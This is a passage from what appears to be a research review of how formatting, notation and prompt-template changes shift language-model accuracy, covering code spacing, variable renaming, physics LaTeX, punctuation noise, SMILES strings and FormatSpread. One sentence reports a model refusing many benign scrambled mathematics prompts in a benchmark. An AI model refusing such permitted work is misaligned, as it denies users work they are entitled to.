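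Most of the narrower rules had little effect on average accuracy. Seven of the other eleven Java spacing rules changed it by less than half a point. In Python, a space between an operator and the name after it lowered average accuracy by 0.95 points. The six casing rules had average effects between −0.85 and +0.32 points.

The flip rates were much higher. On average, a casing rule changed the result for 9.26% of the programs it altered, and a spacing rule for 8.29%. Even for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, 6.09% of results changed. Its rate reached 60% for the worst rule. That figure may be based on few programs, since some rules apply to only a small part of a benchmark.

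Many of these flips were improvements. In one translation task, the original program contained `.factorial`, which the tokenizer splits in the middle of the name. The model named the translated function `comb` but later called it as `combin`, so the program failed. With a space after the full stop, the model translated the program correctly.

Larger models were less affected by changes in spacing. The large versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder had flip rates of 8.51%, 5.71% and 6.26%, while those of the small and medium versions ranged from 7.07% to 10.99%. Size made no significant difference to the flip rate for casing.

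Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the source of these flips, but any small edit might have caused as many. Li and colleagues didn't compare their rules with another kind of harmless edit, such as an added comment. The 8.29% therefore measures how unstable the answers were, and only some of that instability may be specific to spacing.

### Evidence on the cause

Li and colleagues suspected that the damage came from names breaking into different pieces. They sorted the altered programs by whether at least one name was split differently, ignoring added spaces and underscores, and compared the three large models' flip rates between the two groups.

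| Model | Casing rules, same pieces | Casing rules, different pieces | Spacing rules, same pieces | Spacing rules, different pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 8.13% | 11.21% | 7.24% | 11.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.58% | 10.57% | 5.09% | 7.37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.61% | 10.82% | 5.80% | 7.12% |

Answers flipped more often when a name's pieces changed, but they also flipped fairly often when no name was affected. Program length may explain some of the difference, because a longer program has more names that can be split differently and also receives more edits. Under the spacing rules, all three models had their highest flip rates on programs where some pieces merged and others split, and these programs are probably long.

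Splitting code into more tokens was not clearly worse than merging it into fewer. Under the spacing rules, 7.42% of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's results flipped between correct and incorrect where tokens only merged, and 6.48% where they only split. This doesn't fit the idea that fragmentation itself lowers performance, although flip rates also count improvements, and merging may have produced more of those.

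Another possible cause is that the altered code looks unusual. Li and colleagues used GitHub's search to count each pattern with and without the extra space, and the spaced version was always rarer. In Java, `).` appeared 78.9 million times and `) .` only 45,700 times.

However, rarity alone doesn't predict which rules lower accuracy most. The rule that produces `) .` created the rarest pattern relative to the original, but it lowered average Java accuracy by only 0.16 points. Adding a space between a full stop and a name lowered it by 1.15 points, although that pattern was 16% as common as the usual one. That count may be misleading, because a search of source files probably also finds full stops between sentences in comments.

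The researchers also examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the vectors the model computes for each token at successive layers. They compared the vectors at the edited places before and after each change. The similarity was almost zero at the first layer, as expected when different tokens have separate entries in the embedding table. It rose in the middle layers, where models are thought to represent meaning, and fell again at the last layer.

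For most rules, then, the model's middle layers represented the two versions as having largely the same meaning. The exceptions were the rules that turn `()` into `( )` and `).` into `) .`, for which similarity stayed low even in those layers. Only the first was among the three most disruptive of the sixteen narrower spacing rules, although the low similarity would predict high disruption for both.

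None of this evidence separates the effect of changing the token sequence from the effect of changing the pattern of characters. Li and colleagues describe their variants as differing only in tokenization, but an added space is also a new character. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) and *Broken Tokens?* move the token boundaries without changing the text, but TOKDRIFT has no such control.

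Two comparisons suggest that both causes contribute. Llama-3 8B lost 19% of its Java accuracy under the broadest spacing rule. In the *Broken Tokens?* experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 12% on general benchmarks when its whole prompt was split into tokens at random places, with the characters unchanged. The tasks differ, but new tokens alone seem unlikely to explain the larger loss. But byte-level models coped better than token-based ones with ReCode's format changes, which suggests that the tokenizer also plays a part.

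The same uncertainty affects a test on hardware descriptions. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) added redundant parentheses to code that describes digital circuits, without moving other symbols or renaming anything. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then got 21.8% of the circuit behaviours it had previously got right wrong, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 27.0%. The study lists tokenization, learned coding style, prompt wording and compression of the models' weights as possible causes, but its design can't distinguish between them. The figures also leave out any behaviours that the models got right only after the change. Under two other changes in the study, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite got 16.1% and 19.5% of its previously correct behaviours wrong, yet its overall accuracy rose.

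### Removing spaces, indentation and line breaks

Removing formatting from code can save money for developers who pay by the token. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured whether it also makes models less accurate. They put each program into a standard style, then made a second version with as few spaces, line breaks and indents as the language allows. Ten models had to fill in a missing section in the middle of the code. The test set, McEval, has 314 to 355 problems in each of four languages.

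| Language | Input tokens saved | Average accuracy, formatted | Average accuracy, unformatted | Range of changes across models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 31% | 54.6% | 55.0% | −4.2 to +7.6 |
| C# | 25% | 64.4% | 64.4% | −2.9 to +3.5 |
| Java | 35% | 55.6% | 57.5% | 0 to +6.5 |
| Python | 7% | 61.2% | 61.6% | −3.3 to +5.1 |

The four statistically significant changes were all gains. GPT-4o's score in Python, for example, rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. Phi-3.5, the weakest model, had the largest loss, in C++. In Python, the researchers removed only optional spaces, because indentation and line breaks are part of the language, so the Python result is weak evidence about the effect of heavier reformatting.

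These results seem to conflict with TOKDRIFT's, because removing all formatting from Java code changed far more of the text than adding spaces around symbols, yet no model's accuracy fell. But McEval's prompts describe the problem in detail, so a model can rely on the description if the code is hard to read. In most of TOKDRIFT's tasks, the model has to work out what the program does from the code itself.

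Unformatted code may also be more familiar than code with spaces in odd places. Pan and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained plenty of unformatted Java. They found some support for this when they removed one kind of formatting at a time. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| What was removed | C++ | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5% | 77.4% | 67.9% |
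| Optional spaces only | 64.6% | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Indentation only | 66.6% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Line breaks only | 66.9% | 73.9% | 62.8% |
| All three | 67.2% | 76.4% | 67.9% |

Gemini did worse on partly formatted code than on code with no formatting. In Java, removing all formatting cut the number of input tokens by 42% without lowering accuracy, while removing only the line breaks cut it by 22% and lowered accuracy by five points. The amount of change to the tokens therefore can't explain the loss. Half-formatted code is probably rare in training data, as Pan and colleagues suggest. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o showed no significant differences between the versions, so the effect isn't general. Pan and colleagues report only accuracy, not flip rates.

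Models handle unformatted code better as input than as output. Given unformatted input, they still formatted their output almost normally, which saved only about 2.5% of output tokens. When given a detailed instruction to leave out formatting, GPT-4o shortened its output by up to 36%. Its accuracy held in C++, C# and Java but fell from 71.5% to 59.7% in Python. The same instruction reduced Gemini's accuracy in C# from 76.4% to 4.4% because the model removed spaces that the language needs, for example by writing `static bool` as `staticbool`.

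Training worked better than instructions. After fine-tuning on 50 unformatted Java programs, Gemini's output was 36% shorter and GPT-4o's was 25% shorter. Neither model was significantly less accurate than a copy trained on the same programs with normal formatting. *Token Sugar* (2025) trains a model to write in a shorthand that software can expand into ordinary code. The shorthand cuts one example from 40 tokens to 23. A model must be trained to use the shorthand, but any model can read ordinary code with its optional spaces removed.

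Mismatched formatting can also cause errors unrelated to how well a model understands code. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) describes a bug-fixing system that shortened the indentation in the code it gave a model. The model's patches then failed to match the original files until the developers told the model to write four spaces per level, regardless of the input's indentation.

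None of these studies tests a leading model released in 2026. Pan and colleagues' newest commercial model was Claude 3.7, from early 2025, and the SystemVerilog study of September 2026 used small models from 2024. TOKDRIFT's largest models lost about a point or less under the broadest Java spacing rule, so current frontier models may well lose very little on average. Their flip rates could still be substantial, since about one result in sixteen changed even for the best model in TOKDRIFT.

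### Changing a name's casing or its meaning

Changing a name's casing alters its tokens but keeps its words, so it affects accuracy less than renaming, which removes or replaces the words. In ReCode, switching a function's name between `find_char_long` and `findCharLong` lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points on HumanEval and had no effect on MBPP.

Wang and colleagues also renamed the most frequent variable in the half-finished code in three ways. A plausible name chosen by another model lowered scores by 2.8 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP. The uninformative name `VAR_0` lowered them by 3.3 and 4.6. Random letters and digits, such as `z5`, lowered them by 9.4 and 11.1, but this test exaggerates the gap because the model had to succeed with five different random names.

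Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of meaning more directly by giving the same program similar names, neutral placeholders such as `var0`, or misleading names taken from an unrelated program. In one task, the model decided whether a description matched a piece of code. In another, it completed a HumanEval function without seeing the problem description. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

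| Model and task | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, matching | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, matching | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, matching | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, completion | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, completion | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
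| GPT-4o-mini, completion | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Misleading names caused the largest losses in every case, from 15 to 29 points. Tokenization is an unlikely cause, because these names come from real programs and consist of ordinary words. Placeholders like `var0` did less harm, though they look less natural. In code completion, they did less harm than even similar names, perhaps because a similar name can suggest a slightly different task.

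The wrong answers also matched the misleading names. When GPT-3.5 had to choose between the correct description of a program and a description of the program its names came from, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a completion task, Shen and colleagues gave names such as `even_odd_count` to a function that calculated the average distance of numbers from their mean, and GPT-3.5 wrote code that counted even and odd numbers.

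Names mattered much less when the surrounding code contained the answer. In another test, three models had to identify the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, from code that made the type clear. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points across 317 variables, and no difference from the original names was significant. Changing a name's tokens evidently does little harm by itself if the model doesn't need the name.

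The large losses from renaming therefore shouldn't count as formatting effects. A casing change keeps the words in a name, and its average effect in TOKDRIFT was less than a point. Of the six casing rules, the one that converted Python names to the style used for constants caused the largest drop, 0.85 points.

### Formatters and training on equivalent programs

An automatic formatter is the simplest remedy for inconsistent spacing. It parses a program and reprints it in a fixed style, so two programs that differ only in details the formatter controls become identical. Under greedy decoding, the model then gives the same answer for both, but not necessarily the better of the two answers it gave before formatting. In the `.factorial` example, a standard formatter would delete the space that led to the correct translation.

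Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes formatting before the model reads the code and restores a readable style afterwards. It extends two existing formatters, Uncrustify for C++, C# and Java and YAPF for Python. Conversion did not change the parsed structure of any McEval program, and each conversion took 76 milliseconds on average.

Unfinished code is harder to reformat because a formatter usually needs a complete program. The tool separates the last unfinished block from the rest, adds temporary brackets where the remaining code needs them, and removes those brackets after formatting. In the unfinished block, it uses fixed text patterns to find where it can safely change the spacing. Tests of code completion need this step because programmers ask for suggestions while their code is incomplete.

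The text around the code can be cleaned up in a similar way. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) standardises line endings, tabs, trailing spaces and blank lines in the instruction files that coding agents read. It does not change the code blocks in those files, so the blocks would need a separate formatter.

Formatters can't restore lost names or correct misleading ones. Shen and colleagues told models that names might be unreliable and had them replace the names with placeholders before answering, which recovered only part of the loss. They also fine-tuned smaller models on code with placeholder names. CodeT5's score for summarising code with misleading names, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score with the original names fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

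A broader approach is to train a model to recognise that differently written programs can do the same thing. *SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In the first stage, the model rewrites a program and earns a reward if the new version compiles and gives the same results on a set of tests. The new version can't be an exact copy, but a small change such as renaming variables is enough. In the second stage, the model learns to carry out editing instructions while preserving the rest of the program's behaviour. After training, the model can respond to a request by first writing an equivalent version of the code and then editing that version.

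The researchers applied this training to QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025, and gave another copy the same amount of training on editing alone for comparison. They tested both on EditBench, a set of editing requests from real software projects, before and after ReCode-style changes. Consistency is the share of requests whose test results stayed the same after the change.

| Model | Accuracy, original code | Accuracy, altered code | Consistency |
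|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, trained on editing alone | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| QwQ-32B with SEMREP | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

Training on editing alone made the model more accurate but slightly less consistent. With SEMREP, consistency was 14 points higher than with training on editing alone. Accuracy still fell by about three to four points for all four models when the code changed, so SEMREP made individual results more stable without reducing the average drop in accuracy. The scores are based on 108 requests, so one point is about one request. The test also combines changes to docstrings, syntax and format, so the gain in consistency may have little to do with formatting.

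## Tests that rewrite mathematical notation, Unicode text and markup

Tests of notation are harder to control than tests of code because no compiler or unit test can confirm that a rewritten physics problem still means the same thing. Some tests change only the symbols, while others also change the problem's wording or difficulty.

### LaTeX and plain text

*Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gave small models the same physics problems in LaTeX and in plain text and found almost no difference. The researchers took 1,306 questions from a high-school textbook, used character-recognition software to turn its pictures of equations into LaTeX, and made a second version with every LaTeX expression written as ordinary text. Ten models wrote answers and explanations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded them. The table shows the share of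 correct answers.

| Model | LaTeX | Plain text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 66.85% | 68.81% | +1.96 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.79% | 45.21% | +1.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.71% | 46.59% | +0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.76% | 64.52% | −2.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, DeepSeek version | 69.61% | 69.50% | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 84.68% | 86.13% | +1.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.69% | 65.82% | +0.13 |
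| Phi 4 3.8B | 50.61% | 49.12% | −1.49 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning 3.8B | 77.18% | 79.16% | +1.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.67% | 70.11% | −1.56 |

Six models scored higher with plain text and four scored lower, with an average difference of 0.24 points. Even the largest difference is smaller than the margin of error on a single score, about 2.5 points for a test of this size.

The main exception was Phi 4's calculation accuracy, which was 48.3% with LaTeX and 53.1% with plain text. This is weak evidence that plain text works better, because Phi 4 gave slightly fewer correct answers in that format and the calculation score covers only questions that need a calculation.

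The conversion apparently kept the meaning, because many errors such as turning `\frac{a}{b+c}` into `a/b+c`, a different quantity, would have lowered the plain-text scores. But the test may understate the effect of notation, because the set includes conceptual and true-or-false questions, and any question without a formula is identical in both versions. The paper also gives only overall scores, so some individual answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

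### Equations, stories and wording

Nath, Graf and colleagues (July 2026) report a clearer effect in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, but they changed more than notation. They took 85 algebra problems and wrote each in several forms. The table paraphrases one example.

| Form | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Story | George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3. The trip takes six hours. How far did he go? | 360/23 |
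| Equation | x (1/20 + 1/3) = 6 | 360/23 |
| Equation in words | A number times the sum of 1 divided by 20 and 1 divided by 3 is 6. What is the number? | 360/23 |
| Story with new numbers | The speeds are 10 and 2, and the trip takes five hours. | 25/3 |

The version in words is the only one that changes just the equation's notation. The story requires the solver to work out the equation first, which is often the hard part. It is also ambiguous, since "how far did he go" could mean the whole round trip. The last version is a different calculation.

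Nath and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature zero. They report that models often switched between right and wrong answers across the forms, but describe the gaps in average accuracy as modest. Their significance tests compare answering directly with writing Python code that computes the answer, not the forms with one another.

Having the models write code didn't remove the performance differences between forms, and it widened the gap between the best and worst forms for Llama 3.3 70B. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write code, most of its failures came from breaking the output rules rather than from mathematical errors.

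Other mathematics benchmarks include changes to wording or content. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tests models on rephrased problems. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Math-RoB replaces operator symbols with Greek letters in some problems and removes key data from others. Replacing a plus sign with a Greek letter preserves a problem's meaning only if the prompt defines the letter, and a problem with missing data may have no answer. Scores that combine such changes don't measure the effect of formatting.

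### Stray punctuation in word problems

*ArithmAttack* (Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025) inserted punctuation marks at random places between words and numbers, which it left unchanged. The number of marks was 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words. "Tom has 5 apples and buys 3 more" has eight words, so at 50% it would get four marks and might become `Tom ; has 5 apples . and , buys 3 ! more`.

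They ran eight models on two sets of school mathematics problems, about 1,320 from GSM8K and 180 from the easier MultiArith, and told the models to think step by step. The table shows accuracy at each level of noise.

| Model | GSM8K, no noise | 10% | 30% | 50% | MultiArith, no noise | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1% | 56.0% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 97.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.7% | 45.1% | 36.5% | 35.6% | 89.4% | 72.2% |
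| Mistral 7B | 42.1% | 41.6% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Mathstral 7B | 77.6% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 23.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 10.1% | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 99.4% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 67.2% | 93.9% | 88.9% |
| Average | 60.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 85.3% | 72.8% |

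Adding a little punctuation lowered GSM8K scores by 2.6 points on average, and the heaviest level lowered them by 8.3. At that level, the two smallest models lost 12 and 14 points, while most of the larger ones lost 3 to 7. Zephyr, an older and weaker 7B model, lost 13. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length before answering, lost about as much on GSM8K as ordinary models of its size.

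Abedin and colleagues conclude that noise did more damage on GSM8K than on MultiArith, which has easier problems. They base this mainly on the "attack success rate", the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. At the highest noise level, however, seven of the eight models lost more percentage points of accuracy on MultiArith, although its scores are less precise.

More answers changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. Llama 3 lost only 2.6 points on GSM8K, averaged over the three noise levels, but its attack success rate was 16%, meaning that 16% of its correct answers became wrong. That is about 12 problems in every 100, so it must also have correctly answered between 9 and 10 that it had previously got wrong. Without repeated runs on the original problems, it is impossible to tell how many of these changes the punctuation caused.

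The punctuation marks go between words, so most words keep their usual tokens and the prompt gains only a few common ones. Fragmented words therefore can't explain these drops. The unusual pattern of characters is a more likely cause, along with some real confusion about meaning, since a stray full stop can seem to end a sentence and a colon between two numbers can look like a ratio. Abedin and colleagues checked whether the meaning had changed with a sentence-comparison model, which rated the altered problems 100% similar to the originals. That score suggests the model ignores punctuation. If so, it couldn't have detected a change.

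*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell roughly linearly as noise increased for most models, including commercial ones, and that noise containing numbers lowered accuracy more. But an extra number isn't a trivial formatting change, because even a careful reader has to decide whether it belongs to the problem.

### Characters from copying, PDFs and keyboards

Technical text often picks up unusual characters by accident, and only some of them change the problem. The last column shows whether NFKC, the normalisation form that replaces variant characters with plain ones, removes the difference.

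| Source | Change | Same meaning? | Removed by NFKC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typeset formula | Hyphen `-` → minus sign `−` | Yes in a formula, but an error in most programming languages | No |
| PDF extraction | `10²` → `102` | No, it is a different number | No |
| PDF extraction | `fi` → the single character `ﬁ` | Yes in prose | Yes |
| Chinese or Japanese keyboard | `25` → `２５` | Yes | Yes |
| Web page | Ordinary space → non-breaking space | Yes in prose, often an error in code | Yes |
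| Symbol menu | Micro sign `µ` → Greek letter `μ` | Yes | Yes |

Losing a superscript is the most dangerous of these changes. A model that receives "102 metres" instead of "10² metres" can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the error is in the input. Normalising the text afterwards can't restore the exponent.

TokSuite's large drops on styled letters suggest that, for the harmless changes, normalisation matters most, but TokSuite tested small models on whole words written in altered letters. Ordinary copying can introduce a single non-breaking space or joined `ﬁ` into a long problem, which changes far fewer tokens, so these drops are a poor guide to the damage it causes.

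### One molecule, many strings

Tests on molecules are cleaner, because software can write the same molecule in many ways and check that the versions match. SMILES notation describes a molecule by moving from atom to atom and writing each as a letter. Neighbouring letters are bonded, brackets enclose side branches, `=` marks a double bond, and most hydrogen atoms are omitted.

Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, give two strings for the amino acid alanine:

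- `CC(N)C(=O)O` starts at the carbon at one end, moves to the central carbon, notes the nitrogen attached to it, and finishes with the acid group.
- `C(C(=O)O)(N)C` starts at the central carbon and lists the acid group, the nitrogen and the end carbon as its three neighbours.

A molecule can be written as a canonical SMILES, the one standard string that a program chooses for it, or as a randomised SMILES, which can start at any atom. Both are valid and describe the same atoms and bonds.

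GPT-4o's pre-tokenization pattern splits `CC(N)C(=O)O` into `CC` `(N` `)C` `(=` `O` `)O` and `C(C(=O)O)(N)C` into `C` `(C` `(=` `O` `)O` `)(` `N` `)C`. The nitrogen shares a piece with a bracket in the first string but is a separate piece in the second. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) noted that byte-pair encoding can break SMILES strings in ways that don't match the structure of the molecule.

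*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) compared canonical and randomised strings on several tasks. One task was to count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms in each of 54 molecules. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 89% correctly with canonical strings at its highest reasoning setting. Its performance fell by about 40% with randomised strings at every reasoning setting.

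This drop is too large to be noise, but the canonical strings offered a shortcut. They always began at one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other often gave away the answer. A simple chain of four carbons shows the difference, with `*` for the marked atoms:

- In `*CCCC*`, the second mark is five characters after the first, and the path has five bonds.
- In `C(C*)CC*`, which is the same molecule, the second mark is only four characters after the first. The path still has five bonds, because it runs back through the first carbon in the string.

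The mismatch is minor in this small example, but Runcie and colleagues note that in randomised strings the distance typically differs a lot from the number of bonds. Much of the 40% drop may therefore reflect how often the model relied on the shortcut.

The effect was smaller on other tasks, such as matching the atoms in two strings that represent the same molecule. o3-mini succeeded 50% of the time when both strings were fully randomised and 62% when they started at random atoms but otherwise followed the standard order, which leaves long stretches of the two strings identical.

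When o3-mini had to write a molecule's systematic chemical name, randomised strings made little difference. At its highest setting, it named 29 of 100 molecules correctly from canonical strings, but only 16 of those 29 from randomised strings as well. The change of string may not be the cause, because the model's answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Over five identical runs of the whole benchmark, it got 38% of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

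Newer models still depend on the order in which a SMILES string lists a molecule's atoms. Raja and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on eight tasks with nine notations. Each model had eleven scores, giving 176 comparisons of the notations. Canonical SMILES was best or statistically tied for best in 66 of them, and randomised SMILES in 38.

Most of that gap comes from tasks that require recognising closely related molecules. One task is to decide whether two strings show the same molecule with and without an electric charge. Canonical SMILES was among the best for 12 models and randomised SMILES for one. In standard order, acetic acid is `CC(=O)O` and its charged form is `CC(=O)[O-]`, so comparing them character by character nearly gives the answer, but in random order they might be `OC(C)=O` and `CC([O-])=O`. Randomised SMILES won more often, by four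 to none, on a different task that involves telling apart molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements.

Software can remove the problem by converting every string to its canonical form before a model reads it, as a formatter does for code. Developers can also train models on varied strings. *MolReps* (2026) provides training questions that ask a model to translate between notations or restore a standard one. *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations* (Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chemistry models match different SMILES strings for the same molecule.

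### SMILES strings and chemical names

*Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan, Chen and Cho, 2025) reports a more extreme result, but it compares SMILES with systematic names. Alanine's systematic name, 2-aminopropanoic acid, describes the same structure as its SMILES string in a different language, so this change goes well beyond formatting.

In one test, models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o3-mini predicted the products of 300 chemical reactions, once from SMILES strings and once from chemical names. After a correction for chance, the two predictions agreed in 0% to 1% of cases.

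Two predictions counted as consistent only if they were identical. When a task is hard and has countless possible answers, two wrong predictions will rarely match even if the input stays the same, so such low agreement doesn't mean that the notation caused nearly every error. Strict matching may also partly explain why Yan and colleagues found that o3-mini translated between names and SMILES correctly only 0.3% of the time. Runcie and colleagues, who accepted any valid name, measured 10% to 29% for writing names, depending on the reasoning setting.

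Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on matched pairs of SMILES and names, with a penalty for giving different answers to the two. In one comparison, 46 of the 300 reactions changed from inconsistent to consistent and 6 changed the other way. Accuracy stayed about the same, and in many of the newly consistent cases the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions.

### The same structure in XML and JSON

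Markup can make explicit the structure that a compact notation leaves the reader to infer. Raja and colleagues included two formats that list every atom and bond, the XML-based CML and the JSON-based MolJSON. These won 81 and 75 of the 176 comparisons, respectively, more than any other notation. On a task that involved counting hydrogen-bonding sites, switching from SMILES to CML raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 30% to 79% and GPT-5.4-Mini's from 81% to 98%.

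These formats are also among the longest. The canonical SMILES string of a typical molecule takes 28 tokens in Qwen3's tokenizer, and CML and MolJSON take many times more. Extra tokens evidently do no harm when they carry useful information. Familiarity with the format cannot explain the result either, because MolJSON appeared only in April 2026, after the tested models were released, though JSON itself is common in training data.

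CML and MolJSON describe the same kind of graph, so comparing their scores shows how much the markup alone might matter. Their total scores are similar, but CML was among the best formats for counting hydrogen-bond donors with 13 models, and MolJSON with none. Small differences in what each format states explicitly could also contribute to this gap. Raja and colleagues' notations don't all carry the same information, since canonical SMILES omits whether a molecule is left- or right-handed.

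Tables can also be written in several formats. A row in CSV, which separates values with commas, might be `iron,1538`. In JSON it could be `{"element": "iron", "melting_point": 1538}`. Markdown separates the columns with vertical bars, and HTML puts each value between tags. The data are the same, but in CSV a model has to count commas to find the right column, while JSON repeats the column's name beside each value. If the pattern for molecules also holds for tables, JSON should help most when a table has many columns, though it also makes the prompt longer.

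Converting a table to another format can lose information. HTML lets one cell span several columns, which CSV can't express, and a program that reads the product code `007` as a number will write it to JSON as `7`.

### Why one model can show both results

LaTeX affected Llama 3.2 3B very differently in two tests. In TokSuite, the instruction-tuned version lost 18% of its accuracy when questions used LaTeX. In Scaria and colleagues' physics test, the model scored 65.82% with plain text and 65.69% with LaTeX, a relative drop of 0.2%.

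The answer format probably accounts for part of the difference. TokSuite only compares the probabilities of fixed options, whereas in the physics test the model wrote out its reasoning, so it could restate the formula in familiar terms. The physics questions also include text that helps explain each formula. The physics test had 1,306 questions, compared with 64 technical base questions in TokSuite. TokSuite's selection of easy questions also makes a drop more likely.

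Training determines which notations are unfamiliar to a model. The chemistry model ChemDFM-R-14B produced valid molecules 97.6% of the time when it wrote canonical SMILES, but never when it wrote InChI (another standard notation), CML or MolJSON. GPT-5.4-Mini was slightly worse with SMILES but could use the other formats to some extent. A benchmark that used only SMILES would score the specialised model higher and would not show its failures in other notations.

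Stronger models can cope with text far more distorted than any ordinary formatting change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag. Each prompt explained the scrambling and told the model to undo it first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Some of that loss may come from answers that reached the 32,000-token limit, which were counted as wrong.

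The same benchmark contains an accidental formatting change. Reversing text can create control codes by chance, much as LaTeX can inside JSON. To prevent this, Golikov and colleagues put a space after certain backslashes, which turns the fraction command `\frac` into the broken `\ frac`. They made the same change in the unscrambled problems, so the baseline scores already include any harm it did, and the benchmark can't measure it.

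Reasoning helps when a model can first convert the input into a form it handles well, as in the scrambled AIME problems, but it doesn't always remove the difference in performance between notations. Randomised SMILES lowered o3-mini's score on the shortest-path task about as much at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest. The standard notation had made that task easier. Access to software helps more with such tasks. When Runcie and colleagues let the related model o4-mini run code, its score on the whole benchmark rose from 51.7% to 65.7%, and it almost always used a chemistry program for the shortest-path task.

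## Tests that vary the prompt template, and errors in the grading

A benchmark usually puts each question inside a template that adds an instruction, field names such as "Question:" and "Answer:", labels for the options, and often a few worked examples. Researchers can change the template without changing the question. Some of the largest drops reported for formatting come from such tests, but the way the answers are graded probably explains many of these drops.

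### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

Sclar and colleagues generated their formats from a grammar, a set of rules that defines which templates count as equivalent. A simple field has a name, a separator and a slot for text, as in `Passage: <text>`. The grammar can change the separators, the casing of the names, the dividers between fields and the labels in a list of options, but never the words. It also excludes some unnatural combinations, such as line breaks inside fields but not between them.

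Testing every format on every item would cost too much, so their program, FormatSpread, treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format i, it keeps a probability distribution for the format's true accuracy:

Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of items tried so far with format i, Sᵢ is the number the model got right, and αᵢ and βᵢ express a starting guess. In each round, the program draws one value from each format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution, so promising formats get most of the tests. The program uses half its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 tests, its estimate came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the tests equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by about four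 points.

Tests of ten formats per task produced the median gap of 7.5 points and the 76-point gap for LLaMA-2-13B, which occurred on a task that the paper's text doesn't name. The wider search over 320 formats found larger gaps for some models. LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

LLaMA-2-70B's largest gap between formats was on a task of picking which of two endings does not fit a short story. It scored 92% with the best format and 4% with the worst. Guessing would score about 50%, so with the worst format the model almost always chose the ending that fits. It could probably tell which ending fit but failed to follow the instruction to pick the other one.

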